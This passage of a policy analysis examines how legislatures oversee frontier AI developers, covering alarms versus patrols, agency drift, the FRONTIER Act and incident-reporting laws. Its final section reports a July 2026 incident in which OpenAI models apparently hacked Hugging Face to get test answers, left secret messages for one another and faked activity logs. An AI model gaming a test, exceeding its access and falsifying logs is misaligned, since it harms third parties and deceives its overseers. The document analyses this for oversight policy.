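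Sometimes even the developer does not know the facts. The same complaint alleges that OpenAI did not discover the July incident until days after it happened. A fine for concealment cannot make a company report something it has not noticed, so the reliability of self-reports depends partly on how closely developers watch their own models.

### The campaign groups' lawsuit

Campaign groups usually lack a victim's evidence or an employee's access, but they have lawyers and a cause. On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want a court order stopping the companies from developing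 more advanced models, and that they accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the public's health or enjoyment of life.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves enforcement to the Attorney General, so the nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta used the state's general law against unfair business practices. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post, lists the five practices they call unlawful. Two are letting AI systems improve themselves and building AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The other three are releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups also say they had to divert money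 and staff from other planned work to deal with the threat. They may say this because private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property themselves.

A legislature can influence how strictly an industry is regulated by deciding who may bring a case. Noll gives the example of the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed American nuclear power stations and for years refused to hear environmentalists or electricity customers. It never denied or significantly delayed a licence in that period. Congress then required regulators to hear environmentalists, without itself changing how safe a reactor had to be. Noll says the slower licensing and stricter safety rules that followed made nuclear power commercially unviable. Legislators who want campaign groups to watch AI developers should expect a similar effect, which could go further than they intend.

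The lawsuit has given legislators little new information so far. Its opening pages draw on news reports, public filings and warnings by the companies' own executives, all of which legislators could already read. The cost of suing shows that the groups care, which was not in doubt. A court could help verify their claims. If the case goes far enough, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which would give them information that no campaign group now has. As of early December, the case is barely three weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether that will happen.

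Other plaintiffs oppose a slowdown. AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", or slow down together, which the plaintiffs call an illegal restraint on competition (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). In the Lupia and McCubbins model, a second informant keeps the first honest only if it can change what the legislature believes about the facts. Two groups of outsiders who disagree about how fast AI should develop do not keep each other honest in this way unless one of them can find out what is happening inside the companies.

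A lawsuit can still bring a subject to legislators' attention. Swenson notes that the nonprofits filed soon after midterm elections in which Democrats, who have stressed the need to regulate AI, won back control of Congress. Companies may also react to a lawsuit. Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's safety, asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson then said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Florida's request may not have caused the pause, since OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the July breach.

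### What happens when complaints come from one side

Even truthful alarms can distort regulation if people complain about one kind of mistake and not another. *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann, 1996) analyses an overseer who knows less than the agency and relies on the media, interest groups and constituents. When those sources report unevenly, the overseer adopts uneven rules for controlling the agency, and its decisions become biased and inconsistent. A related paper, *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann, 1996), traces the problem to overseers' simple tools and crude information about a complicated subject. For instance, a legislature that can see only whether an accident happened will blame a careful but unlucky regulator and praise a careless but lucky one.

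If the Food and Drug Administration approves a harmful drug, for example, injured patients and their families will protest, but if it delays a good one, most of the patients who would have benefited never find out. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the agency gives too much weight to the harm it might cause by approving a drug and too little to the harm of withholding one, partly to avoid blame.

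For frontier AI, the bias probably runs the other way at first. A regulator that delays a model will quickly hear complaints from the developer, its customers and its investors. If it lets a dangerous model through, the people at risk won't know to object. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, argues that even public-spirited regulators may make poor decisions to keep interest groups quiet and hide their own mistakes. Before a serious accident, a regulator can avoid complaints by letting the developer proceed.

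After an accident, the complaints would come from the other side, and the regulator might become too strict. Noll thinks this pattern suits elected politicians. They avoid opposition by creating regulators that mostly wait for problems, then impose relatively harsh rules once the public is frightened. Whether an organised group campaigns about a risk has little to do with the size of the risk, so a minor danger can get attention before a larger one. Noll proposes giving agencies more money to look for risks and publish what they find, which amounts to more patrolling.

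Campaign groups could correct some of the early bias by complaining on behalf of people who don't know they are at risk, but legislators may stop listening to a group that calls every new AI model a catastrophe. Cameron and Gordon describe research on a similar problem in American appeals courts. A dissenting judge can alert the Supreme Court that colleagues have departed from its doctrine, but the Court may stop paying attention if the judge dissents over every small departure.

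### A comparison with invented numbers

Patrols also miss things, and they cost more. A simple calculation shows when they are worth it. Let *v* be the chance of a violation in a given year and *L* the loss if nobody stops it. Let *d* be the chance that the overseer detects the violation, and *s* the share of the loss that it can still avoid at that point. With the subscript *p* for a patrol and *a* for an alarm, a patrol is the better choice when

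*v* × *L* × (*d*ₚ × *s*ₚ − *d*ₐ × *s*ₐ) > the extra cost of the patrol.

The numbers below are an illustration. They are invented, and do not estimate any real risk.

| | Frequent, visible harm | Rare, irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation in a year (*v*) | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Loss if nobody stops it (*L*) | $50 million | $100 billion |
| Alarm: detection × share still avoidable | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |
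| Patrol: detection × share still avoidable | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Expected loss avoided by an alarm | $5.6 million | $30 million |
| Expected loss avoided by a patrol | $4.5 million | $320 million |
| Patrol's advantage before its extra cost | −$1.1 million | $290 million |

The frequent harm might be a chatbot that gives people bad financial advice. Customers notice, and the company can fix the fault before most of the damage is done. A patrol would catch some cases earlier but miss more of them, so an alarm does better even if the patrol costs nothing extra. If a legislature used both and each detected violations independently, adding the patrol would avoid another $1.7 million of harm a year, so it would be worth adding only if it cost less than that.

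The rare harm might be a model that helps someone release a dangerous virus. An alarm does little here, because by the time it goes off only a tenth of the loss is avoidable. If the patrol costs an extra $50 million a year, it still leaves society $240 million better off on average. It would be worth its cost even if it detected slightly more than one violation in ten, instead of four in ten. But if the chance of a violation were below about 0.17% a year, or one in 580, the patrol would cost more than it saved, and nobody can measure the risk from frontier AI that precisely.

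Legislators also need a political reason to fund the patrol. With a 1% chance of a violation each year, a senator has a 94% chance of serving a full six-year term without one, and voters rarely give politicians credit for preventing an accident. If legislators receive political credit for a tenth of the benefit, or $29 million, they will not spend $50 million of public money on the patrol. But if the law makes developers pay $45 million of the cost, the legislature pays only $5 million, and the patrol becomes worthwhile to legislators.

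In the example, oversight costs society $50 million under either method. Developers may fight a bill that makes them pay most of that cost, and the example leaves out their opposition. Avoiding it would have to be worth more than $24 million to legislators to change their choice. The example also leaves out deterrence, which could favour either method, since a company may behave better if it expects an inspector or fears an angry customer.

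### Dangers without victims, and patrols without public money

Alarms will probably miss hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. Employees and outside researchers are the most likely exceptions because they can find a danger before it causes harm, but employees face serious consequences for speaking out and researchers often lack access.

The recent lawsuits are consistent with this prediction, because both the eight states suing OpenAI over harm to users and the nonprofits argue partly from harm that they say has already happened. The states also want to stop OpenAI from developing AI that improves itself, unless it can ensure that such models are aligned with human values, and the nonprofits ask the court to prevent future disasters. But an overseer cannot tell from a general warning about self-improving AI which model to stop or why. The prediction would be wrong if outside complaints regularly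 led overseers to specific, previously unknown hazards before any incident had drawn attention to them.

The other prediction is that legislatures will enact patrols mainly where developers pay for them, as Illinois did with its annual audits. One law is weak evidence, especially since it had already been enacted when the prediction was made, and the bills that pass over the next few years will be a better test. If legislatures mostly require developers to buy audits, they will get more patrols than they would otherwise pay for, but the auditor's income will depend on the company it audits, which gives it a reason not to report problems.

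## Agency drift and the procedures legislatures write to prevent it

An alarm or an audit can reveal a problem at a developer, but a regulator still has to decide what to do about it, and it may want something different from the legislators who gave it the job. Agency drift is the movement of a regulator's policy away from what those legislators wanted. Legislators can respond to drift after it happens with hearings, budget cuts or a new law. They can also try to prevent it with procedural controls, which are rules on structure or process in the original statute that limit which policies the regulator can adopt.

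### How far a regulator can move

Suppose a law tells a regulator to decide how many days of outside testing an AI model needs before release. The House majority wants 20 days, the President wants 30 and the Senate majority wants 40. Each prefers numbers closer to its own. They pass the law expecting the regulator to choose 30.

The head of the regulator would like 60 days. If the regulator demands 50, the House, the Senate and the President would all prefer 40, so they can agree on a law that overrules it. If it demands 40, the House and the President would like to return to 30, but the Senate majority has what it wants and will not vote for a change. The regulator can therefore move from 30 to 40 without being overruled. A regulator that disliked testing could go down to 20, because the House would block any correction, so the regulator can choose any number from 20 to 40.

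Now suppose an election produces a House majority that wants only 5 days. The law is the same, but the regulator can choose anything from 5 to 40 days. The regulator has more room when the people who must approve a new law disagree more. In practice, two-thirds of both chambers can override a President's veto, which narrows the range somewhat, and 41 of the 100 senators can usually block a bill, which widens it.

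Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast made this argument in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989). They concluded that the threat of a new law controls an agency poorly, because drift often benefits someone who can block the law that would reverse it. The House, Senate and President in the example could all have agreed beforehand to keep the regulator near 30, but once it has moved to 40, the Senate no longer wants to move it back.

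### Procedures written in advance

In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast had explained how legislators might do this. They argued that administrative procedures, which lawyers usually defended as a matter of fairness to the people an agency regulates, also help politicians get the policies they bargained for, even when they don't know enough to write those policies themselves.

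Some procedures work by slowing the agency down. When an agency must publish a draft rule and take comments, opponents can object, and the agency can't surprise Congress with a finished rule that already has supporters. Members have months to pressure the agency before any business has reorganised around the new policy.

Other procedures force an agency to disclose information. Since 1970, federal agencies have had to write a statement of the environmental effects of their major projects. The statute made highway builders collect information that environmental groups wanted, and it gave those groups grounds to sue when the statement was poor, though it did not require the builders to build fewer roads.

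Legislators can also write procedures that favour particular groups, which McCubbins, Noll and Weingast call stacking the deck. When Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972, it required the commission to invite outsiders to draft safety standards, which gave organised consumer groups and manufacturers an early say. Who bears the burden of proof can have an even larger effect. A drug company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but under a 1976 law on toxic chemicals, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical already on sale posed an unreasonable risk. The agency banned most uses of asbestos in 1989 after ten years of work, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban because the agency had not justified it adequately.

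The same choice exists for AI models. When the evidence about a model's safety is inconclusive, the regulator will stop the release if the statute requires the developer to prove that the model is safe, but will let it go ahead if the regulator has to prove that the model is dangerous. Legislators can therefore settle many future cases by assigning the burden of proof, without knowing anything about the models involved.

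### Protecting the bargain from later politicians

In a 1989 commentary on this work, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out that legislators have to worry about their successors as well as the agency. Coalitional drift occurs when later legislators or presidents move policy away from the bargain that the original legislators struck. An agency can then abandon the original policy by obeying the politicians who now oversee it.

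A remedy for agency drift can make coalitional drift worse. If a regulator needs a new appropriation every year, the legislators who created it can cut its budget if it disobeys them, but a later majority can use the same power to underfund it. A regulator with its own income and a leader who serves a long fixed term is safer from that later majority, but it is also harder for its creators to correct. Illinois leaned towards protecting its regulator when it charged the cost of SB 315 to large developers.

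Which danger is greater depends partly on how long legislators expect to stay in power. A party that expects to hold both Congress and the presidency for a decade has little reason to insulate an agency from politicians, but one that expects to lose the next election has a strong reason to do so, even if that reduces its own influence in the meantime.

### The cost of control

Strict procedures also leave a regulator less time and discretion for learning. *Political Control Versus Expertise* (Bawn, 1995) examines this trade-off. Legislators in the model are unsure what the agency will want and what effects a policy will have. Tighter procedures make them surer of what the agency will want but leave the agency less able to find out what the policy will do.

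A simple version shows why a moderate amount of control can be best. Suppose the legislature's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and what it wanted. If the regulator's aims and its technical mistakes are independent of each other, and neither leans in a particular direction, then

expected loss = *σ*²ₐ + *σ*²ₜ,

where *σ*ₐ measures how far the regulator's aims typically are from the legislature's, and *σ*ₜ measures the size of its typical technical mistake. The following numbers are invented.

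| Procedures | Typical gap in aims (*σ*ₐ) | Typical technical mistake (*σ*ₜ) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 4 | 2 | 16 + 4 = 20 |
| Moderate | 2 | 3 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| Tight | 1 | 5 | 1 + 25 = 26 |

Moderate procedures produce the smallest loss here. If the legislature trusted the regulator enough that the gap in aims under loose procedures was only 1, the loss would be 1 + 4 = 5, and loose procedures would be the best choice by a wide margin. Frontier AI makes the choice difficult because legislators distrust the executive and know little about the technology. A statute that listed the exact tests a model must pass would leave a hostile regulator little discretion, but some of those tests would soon be useless.

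*Delegating Powers* (1999), by David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, examines how Congress handled this trade-off in more than 250 major federal laws passed after the Second World War. It records how many provisions gave authority to the executive and which of 14 kinds of constraint came with it, such as time limits, reporting requirements and limits on appointments. Congress delegated less and imposed more constraints when the other party held the presidency.

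John Huber and Charles Shipan, in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), compared American states' laws on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, and labour laws in parliamentary democracies, using a law's length to measure its detail. American state legislatures wrote longer laws when they disagreed with the executive, but mainly where legislators had the capacity to write them, which Huber and Shipan measured by legislators' pay. The effect was also stronger when both chambers opposed the governor, because divided chambers had trouble agreeing on the details.

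Length is a crude measure, because a long law may be mostly exemptions. The finding about capacity is still useful for AI, where a committee may want to limit a regulator but have nobody who can write a workable definition of losing control of a model.

Divided government gives a regulator more room to drift under existing laws, because Congress and the President are less likely to agree on a correction. It also gives Congress a reason to allow regulators less discretion in new laws.

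### When opponents help design the agency

Terry Moe, in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), objected that this account makes the design of agencies look too rational. The losers in a fight over a new agency usually have enough votes to demand concessions. They have no reason to want the agency to succeed, so they ask for divided authority, many chances to appeal and procedures that slow it down. Supporters accept these because they prefer a weak agency to none.

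The American workplace safety system is one of Moe's main examples. Unions wanted the Department of Labor to run all of it, but business groups and their allies opposed concentrating so much power there, and the 1970 law divided the work. The department writes and enforces the rules, an institute in another department does the research, and a separate commission hears employers' appeals.

Moe argues that an agency's supporters are partly responsible for weakening it. They fear that a hostile administration will one day run the agency, so they fill the statute with deadlines and detailed instructions, which also bind a friendly administration. On this view, a procedure in a statute is weak evidence that anybody thought it would produce good regulation, since legislators may have included it only to win a vote.

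Research on how agencies use procedures has also lowered expectations for these procedures. Steven Balla's *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998) tested the idea of stacking the deck on a reform of Medicare's payments to doctors. Congress had intended the reform to help some kinds of doctor at the expense of others, but the comment process gave the intended winners no advantage. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) studied comments on dozens of federal rules and found that agencies changed their rules to suit business commenters more than anyone else. If that holds for AI, a comment period will help developers even when legislators required it to help the public.

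Agencies can also use these procedures for their own ends. Rachel Augustine Potter found in *Bending the Rules* (2019) that officials protect the rules they care about by choosing when to publish them, how long to take comments and how technical to make the text. Legislatures also set deadlines, but a 1985 study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute found that the Environmental Protection Agency had met only 14% of those Congress had set for it.

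Procedures can still be useful. A missed deadline is easy to notice, and in 2002 one gave the House subcommittee a reason to call in the highway safety agency over its tyre data. But such a deadline works as an alarm, and someone in Congress still has to respond to it.

### The FRONTIER Act's controls

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, uses many of these devices. It would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to finish three sets of rules, all of which must go through notice and comment. The rules would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, govern the licensing of independent verification organisations (the private bodies that would assess the largest developers), and define which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office describes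 the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow".

The schedule is very tight for an office that does not exist yet. If the Secretary of Commerce takes two months to choose an Under Secretary and the public has two months to comment, two months remain for hiring staff, drafting all three sets of rules and answering the comments. The bill sets no penalty for lateness, though an outside group could ask a court to order the Under Secretary to act. Lateness would benefit the largest developers, because their duty to hire a verification organisation begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take a client. An Under Secretary who licensed none could postpone that duty indefinitely.

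The FRONTIER Act creates the Under Secretary's position in one line of its definitions, which lets the Secretary of Commerce make the appointment. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay published soon after the bill, notes that the President appoints and the Senate confirms every other Under Secretary of Commerce. Confirmation gives senators a chance to reject a nominee or obtain promises at a public hearing. Without it, Congress would be giving its main rulemaking power over frontier AI to someone it had no part in choosing. The bill does restrain the President elsewhere, by making the Secretary's emergency orders the executive's only way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

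The bill authorises no funding for the office. The Under Secretary could charge large developers a fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. The broader June draft would have given the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing office in the same department. According to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, that draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, up from its current $15 million, and allowed it to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

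An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate appropriations law. Even so, the July bill gives a new office less time to do the work that the June draft would have given to an existing, better-funded one. Moe would expect this result, although nothing in the text shows that anyone intended it. The sponsors may simply have cut a 269-page draft down to a bill they could introduce quickly after the Hugging Face breach, and left the office's budget for later.

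Any state attorney general could opt in to receive developers' reports and could then sue developers that break the rules. This is the bill's best protection against a passive regulator. The Secretary of Commerce cannot dismiss state attorneys general, and because voters in 43 states elect theirs, some will always belong to the party that does not hold the presidency.

Two details weaken the role of state attorneys general. They would opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" issue, with no deadline. An Under Secretary who wanted to keep them out could start by not issuing any, and the states would have to argue in court that they can opt in without regulations. If the federal Attorney General sues a developer over the same violations, the state's case stops until the federal case ends, so a federal Attorney General who wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and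 settle it cheaply.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, would report every year to one House and one Senate committee on the market for verification organisations, including whether there were enough of them and whether they were independent of the AI industry. This is a small police patrol with a fixed schedule, and the Secretary of Commerce could not cancel it. However, the required report does not cover the Under Secretary's decisions, where agency drift would occur. A committee could ask the audit office to study those too, but it would have to do so on its own initiative.

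### Preemption and the cost of a lax regulator

State laws safeguard against federal drift while they remain in force. If the federal regulator becomes lenient, a developer still has to comply with the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Preemption removes that safeguard, which makes flaws in the federal controls more harmful.

The sponsors changed the terms of preemption between June and July. In the June version, preemption would have expired after three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The July version has no expiry date but covers less, leaving states free to legislate on matters such as child safety and their own purchases of AI. Lori Trahan's office says this narrowing won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group.

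An expiry date changes who has to persuade Congress to act. The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, returning powers to the states unless developers who liked the federal rules persuaded Congress to renew it. The July bill's preemption has no expiry date, so the federal regulator would keep its monopoly until people unhappy with it persuaded Congress to repeal the preemption. Since Congress usually finds it easier to do nothing, the July version protects the bargain much better from later majorities, even if they have found that the bargain was a bad one.

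The July text also gives no start date for preemption, so preemption would apply as soon as the President signed the bill. Large developers would have at least a year to publish the federal safety frameworks, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports. States could therefore be unable to enforce their rules on these subjects for several months before the federal replacements were working.

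How much the states would lose is also uncertain. The bill would stop them from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers. The essay on the implementing office describes this as blocking new state laws. But Trahan's office lists three existing laws as examples of its targets: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If Congress passed the clause as written, courts would have to decide what "new" means.

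### A threshold that can only go up

The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Under Secretary could raise this threshold by regulation but not lower it, and would have to review it every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase was justified.

This procedural control blocks drift in only one direction. A regulator that wanted more power could not extend the law to smaller developers, but one friendly to the industry could raise the threshold to 10²⁷ and exempt many models. It would have to explain why those models posed no catastrophic risk, and a court could reject a poor explanation. The legislators who wanted this clause were probably more worried about an overreaching regulator than a weak one.

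The clause could prove a serious mistake because the threshold measures computing power, not danger. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations falls outside the bill's definition of a frontier model, however capable it is. Its developer could still count as a frontier developer because of a larger model, but would not have to provide a transparency report on the smaller one or report incidents involving it.

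The Institute for Law & AI expects better training methods to bring very capable models under the threshold. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability halves every year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start would need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ by the first biennial review. The bill requires the Under Secretary to take such efficiency gains into account, but they are a reason to lower the threshold, and the Under Secretary may only raise it or leave it unchanged. The regulator could therefore follow the statute exactly and still cover fewer of the dangerous models each year.

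Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether the law covers a model, as with the internal OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach. The developer knows the figure that determines coverage and benefits if it is below the threshold.

Other legislatures have left themselves more ways to adjust. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them. The European Union's AI Act starts from a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations and lets the European Commission raise or lower it. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation but has comparable capabilities. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a change to the threshold by objecting within three months.

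The EU arrangement lets the regulator use its expertise and gives elected politicians an easy way to stop it. Congress wrote similar vetoes into American statutes until the Supreme Court struck down the practice in 1983. Congress could still let the Under Secretary lower the threshold after publishing evidence about what smaller models can do. That would allow some drift towards stricter regulation, but a rule that can only be loosened is poorly suited to a technology that needs less computing power every year.

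### Trahan's revisions after the midterms

Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November 2026, just over two weeks after the midterm elections. In the release, which Targeted News Service carried, she promised the full text later. Under the updated version, the Senate would confirm the head of the new office, and states could keep laws stronger than the federal one.

Senate confirmation deals with the weakness in the one-line appointment clause by letting senators refuse a nominee who has no technical knowledge or opposes the law. Senators have much less influence afterwards, because an official can break promises made at a hearing and the Senate can remove an official only through an impeachment trial. Confirmation may also leave the post empty for months while the 180-day deadlines run.

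The change to preemption probably matters more. If stronger state laws survive, the federal law becomes a minimum, and a lenient Under Secretary can no longer reduce a developer's obligations in Illinois. Agency drift would then do less harm, even if it is just as likely. Developers would have to follow several sets of rules, the patchwork Jay Obernolte wanted the July bill to prevent. They would also argue about which state laws count as stronger, especially where a state requires faster reports but fewer audits.

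The timing fits the theory. Democrats had just won control of Congress, but a Republican would remain president for two more years. In July, Trahan needed Republican support to pass anything in a Republican House. By 19 November, she could expect her own party to run the committees in January, and she had good reason to limit what a Republican Secretary of Commerce could do with the law. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) argued that voters had backed AI guardrails and that Democrats could not wait until the 2028 election to deliver them. The timing is only suggestive, because she may also have changed the bill in response to real faults that critics had found in it.

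### Independent commissions after the 2026 removal ruling

Congress has also traditionally protected regulators from hostile presidents by putting independent commissions in charge. The Federal Trade Commission is the standard example. Its five members serve staggered seven-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and the law allowed the president to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935. A new president therefore had to wait for terms to expire before changing the commission's direction, which slowed coalitional drift.

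In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended these protections. The president can now dismiss members of such a commission over policy disagreements. Congress can still require several members, fixed terms and Senate confirmation, but a fixed term does little to protect members whom the president can dismiss at any time. Limits on party membership also lose much of their effect, since a president can dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty.

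The FRONTIER Act never proposed an independent commission, so the ruling does not weaken its text, but it does remove an obvious way to strengthen the act. Legislators who distrust the president will have to rely more on controls that do not depend on an official's job security. They can write the important duties into the statute, so that developers owe them whether or not a regulator issues rules. They can also give outsiders the right to sue, or leave enforcement to people the president cannot dismiss.

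State officials are the clearest example of people outside the president's control. The ruling concerns his power over federal officials, so it gives the White House no control over the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois. Congress therefore gives up more by broadly preempting state laws than it would have a year earlier, because it would leave their subject to a regulator that it can no longer insulate from the president.

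### What divided government should bring

From January 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president. Epstein and O'Halloran's work predicts that any frontier AI law passed under divided government will be tighter than the July bill, which its sponsors wrote when Republicans held both branches. Huber and Shipan's findings support the same prediction, because both chambers will oppose the president. A tighter law would include some combination of Senate confirmation, duties that take effect without new regulations, reports to Congress on the regulator's own decisions and a threshold the regulator cannot simply raise.

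Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also thinks that the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to differing state rules. But the President would have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of both chambers would have to override a veto. A president who dislikes tight controls may prefer no law, which would leave the executive supervising developers through voluntary arrangements that Congress did not write. The prediction is therefore more useful for judging what a law would contain than whether one will pass.

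Congress may also lack the technical staff to write tight rules that work. Long statutes can contain bad definitions, and a precise rule such as the 10²⁶-operation threshold can go out of date quickly. A fair test of the theory would compare the July bill with whatever Congress enacts by the end of 2028. If the new law still let the Secretary alone choose the regulator, made the states' role depend on optional regulations, and allowed the threshold to be raised but not lowered, divided government would have had much less effect than the theory predicts.

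## Incident reporting and the power to act on a report

The FRONTIER Act and every frontier AI law in force or about to take effect require developers to tell a government office when something goes seriously wrong. This duty takes almost no resources from a legislature, but it helps only if the law covers the event, the developer notices and reports it, an official understands the report, and somebody has the power to act. An incident in July 2026 tested several of these steps.

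### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public, apparently to find the answers to an internal test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but did not know who was responsible.

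Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI identified its own models as the source of the attack. OpenAI (2026) called the event "unprecedented" and said its security team had noticed the unusual activity internally. Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two companies made contact. A week later, Hugging Face was still providing more of the detail. Fortune (2026) reported that it had published a 23-page account, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its announcement.

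OpenAI also asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review how the models had behaved. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, their report, published in late August, found that the AI agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI limited the review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards or its investigation had worked. Their report therefore could not establish how early OpenAI might have warned anyone.

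### What each law would have required

California's SB 53, the only American frontier AI law in force at the time, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The law lists four kinds of incident. Two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model, count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. Nothing of this sort happened in July.

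The remaining kind of incident requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies these conditions to the July incident. Outsiders could not tell whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to finish the task. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, since the financial damage was limited and no one was injured. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

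Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency office, went further, telling an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The outside review appeared later that month. Its finding about the faked logs strengthens the case that the models deceived OpenAI, but doesn't settle whether catastrophic risk had risen. A developer in California has to report deception to the state only after somebody has established that it happened, and in this case the public evidence came from a review that OpenAI chose to commission.

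New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way and shorten the deadline to 72 hours. Neither takes effect until January 2027. A similar escape next year would raise the same doubt in all three states.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined reportable incidents more widely. They included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the July incident. That is plausible, but lawyers could still have argued over how much the risk had increased. Newsom ordered new safety rules in September 2026, and LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes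 them as reviving parts of the vetoed bill.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

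The Hugging Face breach fits the code's five-day category, but it may not have caused the kind of harm the Act requires. The Act also excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market, and OpenAI says one of the models involved was a research prototype it never meant to release. OpenAI informed the European Commission anyway.

The FRONTIER Act would be the clearest about what developers must report. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives uses California's four kinds of incident but drops the requirement of death or injury for two of them, unauthorised access to weights and loss of control. Developers would also have to report a model that deceived them, even if no harm resulted. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so a developer might claim that it never lost control because it could have switched the model off at any time. But if a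 model leaves its test environment and enters another company's systems without its developer knowing, that seems a clear case of loss of control, provided the law covers the model.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | The July incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Certain deception by a model; unauthorised access to weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm | 15 days | State official said it was below the threshold |
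| New York: RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours | Law not yet in effect; same doubt |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours | Law not yet in effect; same doubt |
| European Union: Article 55 and code of practice | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Uncertain; OpenAI informed the Commission |
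| United States: FRONTIER Act (bill) | Any unauthorised access to weights or loss of control; certain deception; catastrophic harm | 72 hours | Probably reportable |

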